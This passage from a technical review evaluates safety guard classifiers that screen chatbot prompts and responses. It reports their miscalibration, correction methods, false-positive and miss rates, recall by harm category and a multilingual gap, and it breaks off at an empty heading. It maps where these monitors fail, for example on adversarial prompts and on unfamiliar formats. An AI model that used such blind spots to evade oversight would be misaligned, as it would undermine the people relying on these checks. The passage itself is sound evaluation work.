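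Seven of the twelve datasets contain prompts, four contain responses, and one contains adversarial prompts and the responses to them. Because each guard and dataset has its own harm categories, the researchers compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". They computed ECE with 15 bins. The table gives each guard's average ECE over the seven prompt sets and the four response sets, in percent, with the lowest and highest value on a single set.

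| Guard | Prompts | Range | Responses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0–68.1 | 22.7 | 14.2–29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2–34.7 | 23.2 | 12.8–29.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6–33.4 | 24.0 | 11.1–32.3 |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7 | 8.0–50.5 | 26.1 | 18.1–30.9 |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0 | 8.2–59.4 | 19.4 | 15.2–25.6 |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | 28.0 | 15.1–52.5 |
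| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | 17.8 | 13.1–25.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 7.7–17.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4–33.8 | 18.8 | 12.8–23.3 |

The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge), both above the 10% that usually counts as poor. The ranges may matter more to an operator than the averages. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a good result on a public test set is weak evidence of good calibration on the operator's own traffic.

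On WildGuard's test prompts, most confidence values from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were between 90% and 100%. An appendix lists six of the nine guards as overconfident, all except the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge. The Aegis guards still had an average ECE of about 22% on prompts, so overconfidence can't be the only cause of a high ECE.

Some of the measured error is probably disagreement about policy. WildGuard's value of 33.8% comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which OpenAI's staff labelled by the company's rules. If a guard confidently flags a text that its developers consider harmful but OpenAI does not, the audit counts the verdict as a confident mistake. An operator whose policy differs from the guard's would have the same problem.

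Adversarial prompts are prompts that people or programs write to get past safety measures. All six guards that handle prompts had a higher ECE on these than their average ECE on the ordinary sets.

### The model that wrote the response

A guard's calibration also depended on which language model wrote the responses. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to harmful requests by the model that wrote them and kept the ten largest groups. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on the 69 responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on the 45 from Solar, another open model. With groups this small, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but a difference of 39 points is unlikely to be.

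The researchers suggest that training on responses from a single model is a cause. Llama Guard had learned from replies that a version of Llama wrote, so Llama 2's responses would have looked familiar. The averages over the ten groups support this explanation:

- The three Llama Guards and the two Aegis guards, each trained on responses from one model or model family, averaged between 24.8% and 31.7%.
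- WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers, trained on responses from a wider range of models, averaged between 18.6% and 20.1%.

The HarmBench classifiers had an advantage here because their developers had used the same responses as a validation set. WildGuard had no such advantage, so its average ECE of 19.8% is better evidence that variety helps. Its calibration still depended heavily on which model wrote the responses, with ECE ranging from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala.

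On responses from GPT-4, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%. GPT-4 had refused the requests so clearly that its responses were easy to classify. On GPT-3.5's responses to the same requests, the guards' ECE ranged from 0.0% to 39.1%. A guard that seems perfectly calibrated on a cautious chatbot's responses may therefore become unreliable when the operator switches to another chatbot.

### Three corrections

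Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard itself unchanged. Each one replaces the logit difference d with a new value.

| Method | New difference | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | d / T | Labelled examples, to fit T |
| Contextual calibration | d − d₀, where d₀ is the guard's difference for a blank input | The guard's instructions and a blank input |
| Batch calibration | d − ln(m / (1 − m)), where m is the average p(unsafe) over a batch | Unlabelled texts from the stream |

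Temperature scaling lowers an overconfident guard's confidence. With T = 2, a difference d of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 98% to 88%. The sign of d doesn't change, so neither does any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

The other two methods are meant to remove a guard's general bias towards one label. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each label by the probability the guard gives that label on a blank input. Batch calibration divides it by the label's average probability over many texts. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the formulas in the table. Like the base-rate correction, each method adds a constant to every logit difference, so it can change verdicts.

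Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that tests whether a model mistakes safe requests for dangerous ones, and applied that value to every other dataset. On responses, this lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration did much worse on responses, raising average ECE for seven of the nine guards, including MD-Judge, which rose to 33.3%.

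Temperature scaling works better if the labelled examples resemble the texts that the guard will score. On the prompts in WildGuard's test set, the temperature fitted on XSTest reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data reduced it to 16.4%. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted the temperature on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. ECE fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value in four general-purpose language models. The fitted temperatures were about 6 to 9, so these models had been extremely overconfident.

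### Test sets that contain only harmful prompts

On prompts, contextual calibration seems to be the best of the three methods, with the lowest published average for four of the six guards. But two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain no safe prompts. A program that called every text "unsafe" with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on both. Any correction that pushes all scores far enough towards "unsafe" will therefore appear to improve calibration on those two sets.

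This is clearest with WildGuard. It gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so d₀ = ln(0.005/0.995) = −5.3, and contextual calibration adds 5.3 to every difference. This raises a prompt's probability of being unsafe from 1% to 67%. Every prompt with an original score above 0.5% becomes "unsafe" at the usual threshold.

This reduced WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe.

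The defensive Aegis guard is instead biased towards "unsafe", giving a blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration therefore shifted its scores towards "safe". Its ECE fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI's dataset but rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on the HarmBench prompts.

A fairer comparison leaves out the two harmful-only sets and XSTest, which the researchers used to fit the temperature. The four remaining sets are OpenAI's dataset, ToxicChat, and the test prompts from Aegis and WildGuard. Each cell gives the published average over all seven prompt sets, then the average over these four, in percent.

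| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 / 19.6 | 26.3 / 19.0 | 25.8 / 16.3 | 29.1 / 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 / 22.8 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 20.0 / 24.1 | 24.1 / 22.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 / 20.6 | 16.1 / 20.6 | 15.4 / 22.8 | 21.3 / 22.0 |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7 / 18.8 | 22.8 / 20.0 | 21.7 / 14.9 | 29.5 / 21.7 |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0 / 14.8 | 21.7 / 16.3 | 21.8 / 14.9 | 28.7 / 19.3 |
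| WildGuard | 14.4 / 21.3 | 14.0 / 20.0 | 24.1 / 35.7 | 21.3 / 22.4 |

On the four mixed sets, contextual calibration clearly helps only the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis guard. For Llama Guard 2 and 3, its effect changes from a small improvement to a small deterioration. A temperature taken from XSTest changes little and makes the calibration of both Aegis guards slightly worse. Among the uncorrected guards, WildGuard drops from first place to fifth, and the permissive Aegis guard becomes the best calibrated.

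Contextual calibration also assumes that a blank input should favour neither label, which is doubtful when the task is detecting harm. This is reasonable when classifying film reviews as "positive" or "negative", but an empty message to a chatbot is harmless, so WildGuard's 99.5% may be correct.

### Why batch calibration depends on the share of harm

Batch calibration assumes that an unbiased guard would give "safe" and "unsafe" the same average probability, which is roughly true if half the texts are harmful. Suppose instead that 1% of texts are harmful and the guard is perfectly calibrated, so its average p(unsafe) is 0.01. Batch calibration treats this low base rate as bias in the guard and adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every text. A text with a 2% probability of harm then gets 67%.

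Batch calibration uses unlabelled texts to adjust the scores as if the base rate were 50%. The method of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker also uses unlabelled texts, but it estimates the stream's base rate and adjusts the scores to fit it.

The audit's results follow the share of harm closely:

- In the SafeRLHF responses, half of which are harmful, batch calibration did not raise the ECE of any of the nine guards.
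- In the responses from WildGuard's test set, 17% of which are harmful, it raised the ECE of seven guards. MD-Judge's went from 7.7% to 22.9%.
- In SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is harmful, it raised the ECE of all six guards. WildGuard's went from 4.4% to 25.2%.

Liu and colleagues also suspect that the proportion of harmful texts in each test set explains the poor results. They used each whole test set as the batch, so a shortage of texts can't have been the problem. The method would work even less well in a live service, where harmful texts are rarer than in any of these mixed test sets.

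### Blank inputs and blank responses

To look for causes of the miscalibration, Liu and colleagues gave the guards inputs with almost no content. Five of the six prompt guards rated a single space more likely to be safe than unsafe. When the researchers replaced the space with the word "unsafe", the probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2% for Llama Guard and from 90.5% to 53.1% for Llama Guard 3, but only from 99.5% to 92.0% for WildGuard.

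A message consisting only of the word "unsafe" is harmless, so a single word can evidently sway some guards without any context. Identity terms have a similar effect on comment classifiers. But many guards also output "unsafe" as their verdict, so some may have repeated the word from the message. An alarming word that isn't also a verdict might have had less influence.

Another test used the three Llama Guards, which can classify either the prompt or the response. The researchers took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a space, and asked the guards to classify the response, so the right answer was always "safe". The table gives the average probability of "safe", in percent.

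| Guard | After safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9 | 16.4 |

The guards were partly classifying the prompt when the task was to classify the response. This would produce confident mistakes whenever a chatbot properly refuses a harmful request.

Blank responses are unusual, but Lek and colleagues found the same problem with real ones. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt, then measured how much more often each guard called the response unsafe after the unsafe prompt. The increase was 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 13 for Llama Guard 4, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard.

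WildGuard's result is surprising because so many of its training prompts came with both a refusal and a compliant answer. Such pairs should teach a guard that a harmful prompt can have a harmless response, but they were evidently not enough. The increase was below one point for two other guards, ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which Lek and colleagues attribute to these guards' separate templates for prompts and responses. Llama Guard's instructions for the two tasks differ mainly in whether they name the user or the chatbot.

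### Newer guards and training for calibration

Lek and colleagues also measured ECE for 12 guards on seven datasets. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5%, and the other 11 averaged between 10.9% and 25.8%. Poor calibration persists in newer guards, as Llama Guard 4 averaged 12.7%, worse than its predecessor. One of the seven datasets contains only harmless prompts, so a guard that confidently called everything safe would have an ECE of zero there. This distortion is the opposite of the one in the earlier audit.

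ECE values from different studies are hard to compare even when the guard and the dataset are the same. On OpenAI's dataset, WildGuard's ECE was 33.8% in the earlier audit and 20.6% in the later one. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on that dataset, but *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reported 4.5%. The guard's F1 also differed, at 66% and 79% respectively, so the two teams must have turned its output into verdicts differently. Lek and colleagues used its "strict" mode. Operators choosing between guards should therefore compare ECE values from a single study or measure ECE on their own texts.

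Guards can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar kinds of text. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the guard that writes only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Three newer training methods have also improved calibration, at least for some guards.

Lek and colleagues changed what the guard predicts. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and estimates how well it could fill them in if the text were safe, and how well if it were unsafe. The score is

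s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

and p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The idea is that the guard has to account for the whole text and can't rely on one alarming word. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE in their comparison, but it still exceeded 14% on three of the seven datasets. The researchers also tested a version of the same model that predicts the label directly, but they reported only its detection performance. It is therefore unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the new method. The formula for p(unsafe) also assumes that half of all texts are harmful, so a live service would still need a base-rate correction.

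Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guards to give similar scores to sentences with the same meaning. In their example of inconsistent scoring, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. They had a language model paraphrase each response, calculated one target score from the guard's scores for the paraphrases, and fine-tuned the guard to score every paraphrase closer to that target. The method needs no human labels. Four of the six guards they retrained also became better calibrated, although this was not a goal of the training. The table gives ECE on the BeaverTails responses, in percent, for the larger version of each guard.

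| Guard | Original | Original, with temperature | Retrained | Retrained, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

Consistency training improved Llama Guard 3's calibration about as much as temperature scaling did, and combining the two improved it more. Consistency training made the calibration of IBM's Granite Guardian worse until the researchers also applied temperature scaling. The fitted temperature was 0.57, which raises confidence, so the training had made this guard underconfident. Consistent scores are evidently not always calibrated, since a guard can give every paraphrase the same wrong probability.

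The fitted temperature for ShieldGemma and the original Llama Guard 3 was 5, the highest reported for any guard. Liu and colleagues searched only temperatures up to 5, and the larger temperatures in *Safety-Flag* suggest that this limit could make temperature scaling less effective for some models. No temperature could have fully corrected ShieldGemma's confidence, because its accuracy was 48% and confidence can't fall below 50% when there are two labels.

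Pham and colleagues trained for calibration directly and tested the result on unfamiliar kinds of text. The smallest Qwen3Guard was well calibrated on eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses, the formats it had learned from, with an ECE between 2% and 9%. Its ECE was 49.2% on logs of AI agents using software tools, and 41.4% and 39.5% on two tests with policies it had not seen in training, so its probabilities were almost useless in those settings.

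To correct this, the researchers turned 1,000 safety cases into several formats each, including conversations and agents' logs, and fine-tuned the guard on about 8,500 examples. For each example, they compared the guard's confidence c with r, the average probability that it gave to the correct label on other versions of the same case. They added this penalty to the training loss:

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

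The penalty is zero if c and r are within five percentage points of each other. Beyond that, the penalty for overconfidence is twice the penalty for underconfidence. The table gives ECE, in percent, for the resulting guard, UniGuard, and for versions that replace the penalty with other corrections.

| Version | Agents' logs | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
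| No correction | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Penalty in training | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Thermometer uses a small additional model to predict a temperature for each output. It nearly matched the penalty without changing the guard's training, so a temperature that varies with the input may achieve most of the gain. A single temperature was much less effective, as in the earlier audit. UniGuard still made many mistakes, with an F1 between 65% and 75% on these tests, but its confidence was a better guide to which verdicts might be wrong. With a threshold chosen on training-style data to accept at least 80% of verdicts without further review, UniGuard accepted 73% to 78% on the new tests, compared with 34% to 42% for the version without the penalty.

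## Which way guard models err, and on which kinds of harm

Two guards with the same ECE can make opposite mistakes, one blocking harmless questions and the other letting threats through. *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology released in July 2026, measures both errors in 13 models on the same sets of texts. One model flagged 85% of the benign texts, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. Guards also miss some categories of harm far more often than others, although part of that variation comes from the test sets' labels.

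### Thirteen models on the same texts

Hu took about 200 items, roughly half harmful and half benign, from each of seven existing benchmarks. BeaverTails contains questions with a chatbot's answers, XSTest mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound dangerous, and WildGuard includes jailbreaks. ToxiGen has statements about social groups, and Ethics describes moral and immoral acts. The other two are Aegis and ToxiChat, which consists of dialogues derived from Reddit and is a different dataset from ToxicChat.

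Six of the models are older, general-purpose open language models, four are guards and three are reference models. The general-purpose models chose between (A), flag the text, and (B), don't flag it. Their confidence was the probability they assigned to the chosen letter. The table covers all seven benchmarks, in percent, with the reference models in the last three rows.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE |
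|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 | 19.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 | 12.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.5 | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7 | 19.4 | – |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7 | 24.9 | 14.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

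Part of the contrast between Llama and OLMo comes from which letter stood for which answer. Hu repeated the test on three benchmarks with the letters swapped, so that (B) meant "flag" instead of (A). Llama's average false-positive rate on these benchmarks fell from 88% to 37%. On Ethics, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Llama evidently favored (A) regardless of its meaning, and OLMo favored (B) on at least two of the three benchmarks. The results barely changed when Hu reran models with different random seeds or dropped one benchmark at a time, but these checks could not detect a preference for one letter because they kept the letters the same.

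The wording of the instruction also mattered, since a paraphrase cut Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. The table therefore shows each model's results under one prompt, and an operator who writes a different one should measure both error rates again.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers. Its errors were split almost evenly between false positives and false negatives, so the underlying model can do much better than flagging nearly everything.

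### Guards and the limits of their policies

The four guards gave verdicts in their own formats, such as "safe" and "unsafe", rather than choosing between letters. Hu left Ethics out of this comparison because judging whether an act is moral isn't a guard's job. The figures are percentages averaged over the other six benchmarks.

| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
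| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Average of the six general-purpose models | 32.9 | 18.2 | 20.5 |

All four guards flagged fewer benign texts than the general-purpose models did on average. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average considerably, but the average without it is still about 23%, higher than any guard's rate.

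In exchange, two guards missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma, Google's guard, missed most of those from BeaverTails, whose 14 categories include financial crime and privacy violations. According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper that introduced the guard, it targets only sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Its high miss rate on BeaverTails therefore mostly reflects its narrower scope. The misses still matter to an operator who needs to catch fraud, but retraining the guard on more examples of its four harm types would not fix them.

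WildGuard had the best balance of errors, partly because its training data overlapped with the benchmark of the same name. Aegis's training data also overlapped with its own namesake benchmark. The overlap explains little of the guards' better calibration, since their average ECE was about 13% with or without the overlapping results.

### Calibration on harmful and on benign texts

*Safety-Flag* also reports ECE separately for texts whose true label is harmful and those whose true label is benign. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on the harmful texts and 0.730 on the benign ones. It classified about 92% of the harmful texts correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. On the benign texts it was right only 15% of the time, and the ECE of 0.730 implies an average confidence of about 88%.

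Measuring calibration separately on harmful and benign texts partly measures the direction of the errors again, because even perfectly calibrated scores can produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy within each class. Suppose a classifier gives 100 texts a harm score of 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. It is 80% confident and always right on the harmful texts, a gap of 0.20, and 80% confident and always wrong on the 20 benign texts, a gap of 0.80. A gap on one class alone therefore does not prove miscalibration, but Llama's ECE of 36.8% on all texts together confirms that its scores were miscalibrated.

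An operator sees the verdict but not the true label, so it is more useful in practice to know how often each kind of verdict is correct. Llama's error rates imply that 52% of its flags and 66% of its decisions not to flag were correct on the balanced test. Its average confidence was about 90%.

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the five models that Hu ranks, 12.7%, and also missed the most harm. (Qwen2.5-32B had a slightly lower ECE, but Hu left it out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision.) Two things explain OLMo's result:

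- OLMo was less confident than the others. Its accuracy was 68%, and the published figures imply an average confidence of about 80%. Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time but about 99% confident, so its gap was larger.
- OLMo's errors in confidence partly cancelled. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful texts, where it was too confident, and 0.063 on benign texts, where it was apparently not confident enough. When the two kinds of text share a bin, correct verdicts on benign texts offset missed harm.

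Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 (OLMo) to 6.0 (Mistral-7B). Llama's temperature of 9 lowers a confidence of 99% to about 62%. Llama's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but the model still flagged 85% of the benign texts.

### Sending the least confident verdicts to people

A model's confidence can also help an operator decide which verdicts people should check. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence and set aside the least confident half for human review. Averaged over the six general-purpose models, the error rate fell from 26% for all verdicts to 15% for the remaining half.

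The last column of the table, calculated from the error rates, gives the share of each model's errors that fell in the half for review.

| Model | Errors, all verdicts | Errors, confident half | Share of errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |
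| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 64% |

Review improved OLMo's results least, despite its low expected calibration error (ECE). Many of OLMo's misses were made with high confidence, and confident verdicts never reach a reviewer under this scheme. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated numbers had a lower ECE (4.0% for OLMo) than the letter probabilities but were worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, found language models so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. Operators sometimes have to use stated confidence because some services, including the one for gpt-5.4-mini, don't reveal the probabilities.

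OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its moderation service, likewise suggests using category scores to select content for human review. But nobody can review half of a large service's traffic, which would be 500,000 outputs for the chatbot with a million. When Hu set aside only the least confident fifth, the error rate on the rest was 7.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, 12.6% for Gemma and 29.0% for OLMo.

### From a balanced test to a stream with little harm

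Hu balanced the test so that a model could not do well by flagging everything. Precision is therefore much higher on such a test than it would be on live traffic.

Gemma-2-9B had the highest F1 of the five ranked models, with a false-positive rate of 27.2% and a miss rate of 7.5%. If 1% of 10,000 texts were harmful, it would flag about 93 of the 100 harmful texts and 2,693 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision would be about 3%, compared with 77% on the balanced test. The following figures apply the same calculation to other models.

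| Model | Precision at a 50% base rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77% | 3.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82% | 4.5% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 6.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 93% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 93% | 12.1% |

Precision in practice could be higher, because several of the benchmarks use benign texts that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Gemma's false-positive rate was 34% on XSTest but 7% on ToxiChat. At its ToxiChat error rates, its precision would be about 11% if 1% of texts were harmful.

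To compare models at different base rates, Hu combines the two errors into one cost. With base rate π, false-positive rate F, miss rate M, and a miss counting λ times as much as a false flag,

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

By this measure, *Safety-Flag* recommends OLMo when at most 5% of texts are harmful. But the comparison omits flagging nothing, which has F = 0 and M = 1 and therefore a loss of πλ. At a base rate of 1% and equal weights, the loss is 0.102 for OLMo and 0.010 for flagging nothing.

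At that base rate, using OLMo is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false flag. By then Qwen2.5-32B is better still, so OLMo is never the best choice. Llama Guard 3 would be worth using once a miss was about seven times as bad as a false flag, if its error rates carried over to the stream.

Base rates also affect F1 scores averaged across test sets. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guards by their average F1 on WildGuard's test prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest, even though its error rates are the same. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive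 rate), which don't depend on the base rate. It worked on the comparison with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards.

### Recall in eight categories of harm

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open models on 79,331 texts and calculated recall for eight categories of harm. Three of the 14 are small text classifiers rather than guard models: EthicalEye (which detects toxicity), MetaHateBERT (hate speech) and PoliteGuard (impoliteness). The table therefore also gives an average for the other 11, calculated from the published figures.

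| Category | Average recall, all 14 | Average recall, 11 guard models | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 78% | 90% | 99% (MD-Judge) |
| Violence | 71% | 85% | 99% (MD-Judge) |
| Hate speech | 62% | 66% | 89% (Qwen Guard) |
| Sexual content | 59% | 63% | 89% (Qwen Guard) |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 67% | 86% (MD-Judge) |
| Harassment | 54% | 50% | 90% (EthicalEye) |
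| Profanity | 51% | 47% | 92% (EthicalEye) |
| Threats | 43% | 46% | 73% (Qwen Guard) |

Average recall was highest for suicide and self-harm and lowest for threats, whether or not the average included the small classifiers. No model led in every category. MD-Judge caught 99% of the texts about suicide and self-harm but 43% of the profanity, while EthicalEye caught 92% of the profanity but 19% of the violence. Size didn't predict recall. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard caught 84% of all harmful texts, while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

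Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure because they consider a miss riskier than a false flag. Qwen Guard's lead depends on that choice and on their decision to count "controversial", the label it uses besides "safe" and "unsafe", as unsafe. Counting "controversial" as safe would cut the guard's recall from 84% to 47% and move it from first place to tenth. It would also cut the false-positive rate from about 46%, based on the published figures, to about 7%.

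### Missed harm or a different policy

Low recall can mean that a guard missed harm, or that it used a different definition of harm from the test set's. Harsh and colleagues' results mix the two, because the categories come from different sources. All 173 texts about suicide and self-harm come from BeaverTails, which has human labels. Most of the threats and all or nearly all of the profanity come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text split into prompts and continuations, which has labels from Perspective in this test.

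For each of these web texts, the researchers averaged Perspective's scores for the prompt and the continuation, and labeled the text unsafe if the average for any of seven kinds of toxicity exceeded 0.5. But they tested the guards on the prompts only. If a text was labeled unsafe because of an insult in the continuation, the guard apparently never received the insult, and its "safe" answer still counted as a miss.

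Many of the supposed misses were also borderline. Llama Guard 4 missed about 28,900 texts at a Perspective threshold of 0.5 but only about 9,700 at 0.7, so about two thirds of the misses were texts that Perspective had scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising the threshold increased the guard's recall from 33% to 50%, although its verdicts did not change. The ranking of the top guards was the same at every threshold, so it is more reliable than the recall figures.

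Harsh and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard 4 relies on keywords, because it missed 19% of "explicit" harm and 83% of "implicit" harm. The 83% matches its average miss rate for harassment, threats and profanity. But it missed 88% of profanity, which is what a keyword filter catches most easily. A difference in policy is a better explanation, at least for profanity, since the guard's 14 hazard categories don't include swearing. It caught 92% of HarmBench and 93% of StrongREJECT, two sets of plainly harmful requests.

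Policy doesn't explain all the errors, though. The small version of ShieldGemma caught only 17% of the harassment, one of its four target harms, but 96% of the texts about suicide and self-harm, which its developers say it doesn't directly predict. Either Perspective and Google define harassment very differently, or the guard misses much of it. Someone would have to read a sample of the missed texts to tell which.

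Other researchers have handled such differences by changing the policy. When ShieldGemma's developers tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, they gave it OpenAI's definition of each harm and combined the verdicts. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy covering fraud, hacking and other harms beyond the four that ShieldGemma advertises. A miss under either policy may be weak evidence of how ShieldGemma performs under its own, so its scores in different studies can measure performance on quite different tasks.

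Even a test with matching definitions can contain disputed labels. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu checked the labels of six benchmarks by having two newer language models relabel 25 items from each. Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Aegis, kappa was 0.91 between the two models but only 0.68 and 0.61 between each model and the benchmark's labels. On a balanced set of 25 items, the last two values correspond to about four or five disagreements with the labels. Some of the errors Hu counted on Aegis may therefore be errors in its labels, unless the two relabelling models share a bias.

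### Test sets without benign texts on the same topic

High recall on violence and self-harm is also limited evidence that guard models classify these harms well, because the comparison by Harsh and colleagues could measure false positives only on RealToxicityPrompts, the source of all 35,938 safe texts. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests. BeaverTails includes harmless items, and Hu used about 100 of them, but Harsh and colleagues kept only the harmful ones.

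The test therefore has few, if any, benign questions about suicide or violence like those people ask a chatbot. A guard that flagged every message containing the word "suicide" could have high recall on self-harm and lose almost no precision on this test, although it would block people looking for a helpline. The missing false-positive rates matter most for the categories with the highest recall.

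Nearly every guard had a lower F1 on the web texts alone, where safe and unsafe texts come from one source, than in the full analysis. Qwen Guard's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.69. On the three harmful-only sets, every model had 100% precision because there were no safe examples to flag by mistake, so F1 rose with the share of examples flagged.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guards more fairly by setting every model's threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%. In this test by its own developers, the Iris guard caught 75% of 93 harmful requests about self-harm, and the best of eight other configurations caught 69%. On 74 harmful responses about self-harm, the figures were 93% and 51%. The difference on requests is only six texts and could easily be chance, but the difference on responses is too large to be easily explained that way.

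Self-harm looks harder to detect here than in the comparison of 14 models, where the guard models caught 90% on average. The texts and models also differ, so the limit on false positives may explain only part of the difference.

Categories also overlap, which affects recall for any single kind of harm. Iris Content Guard gives a separate score for each of 14 categories. It caught 78.6% of harmful requests when any score above the threshold counted, and 75.3% when only the labelled category's score counted. The gap was largest for sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with sex crimes and fraud. Such mix-ups matter when an operator handles categories differently, for example by sending self-harm to a crisis team and fraud to investigators, but not when the operator only blocks texts.

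## Guard models tested across languages

A guard with tolerable error rates in English can make far more errors in another language. On one multilingual test set, a small guard, HaloGuard, flagged 22% of harmless English prompts and 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report that introduced it. Most comparisons of guards use English texts, so they cannot show such differences.

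### Where the errors come from

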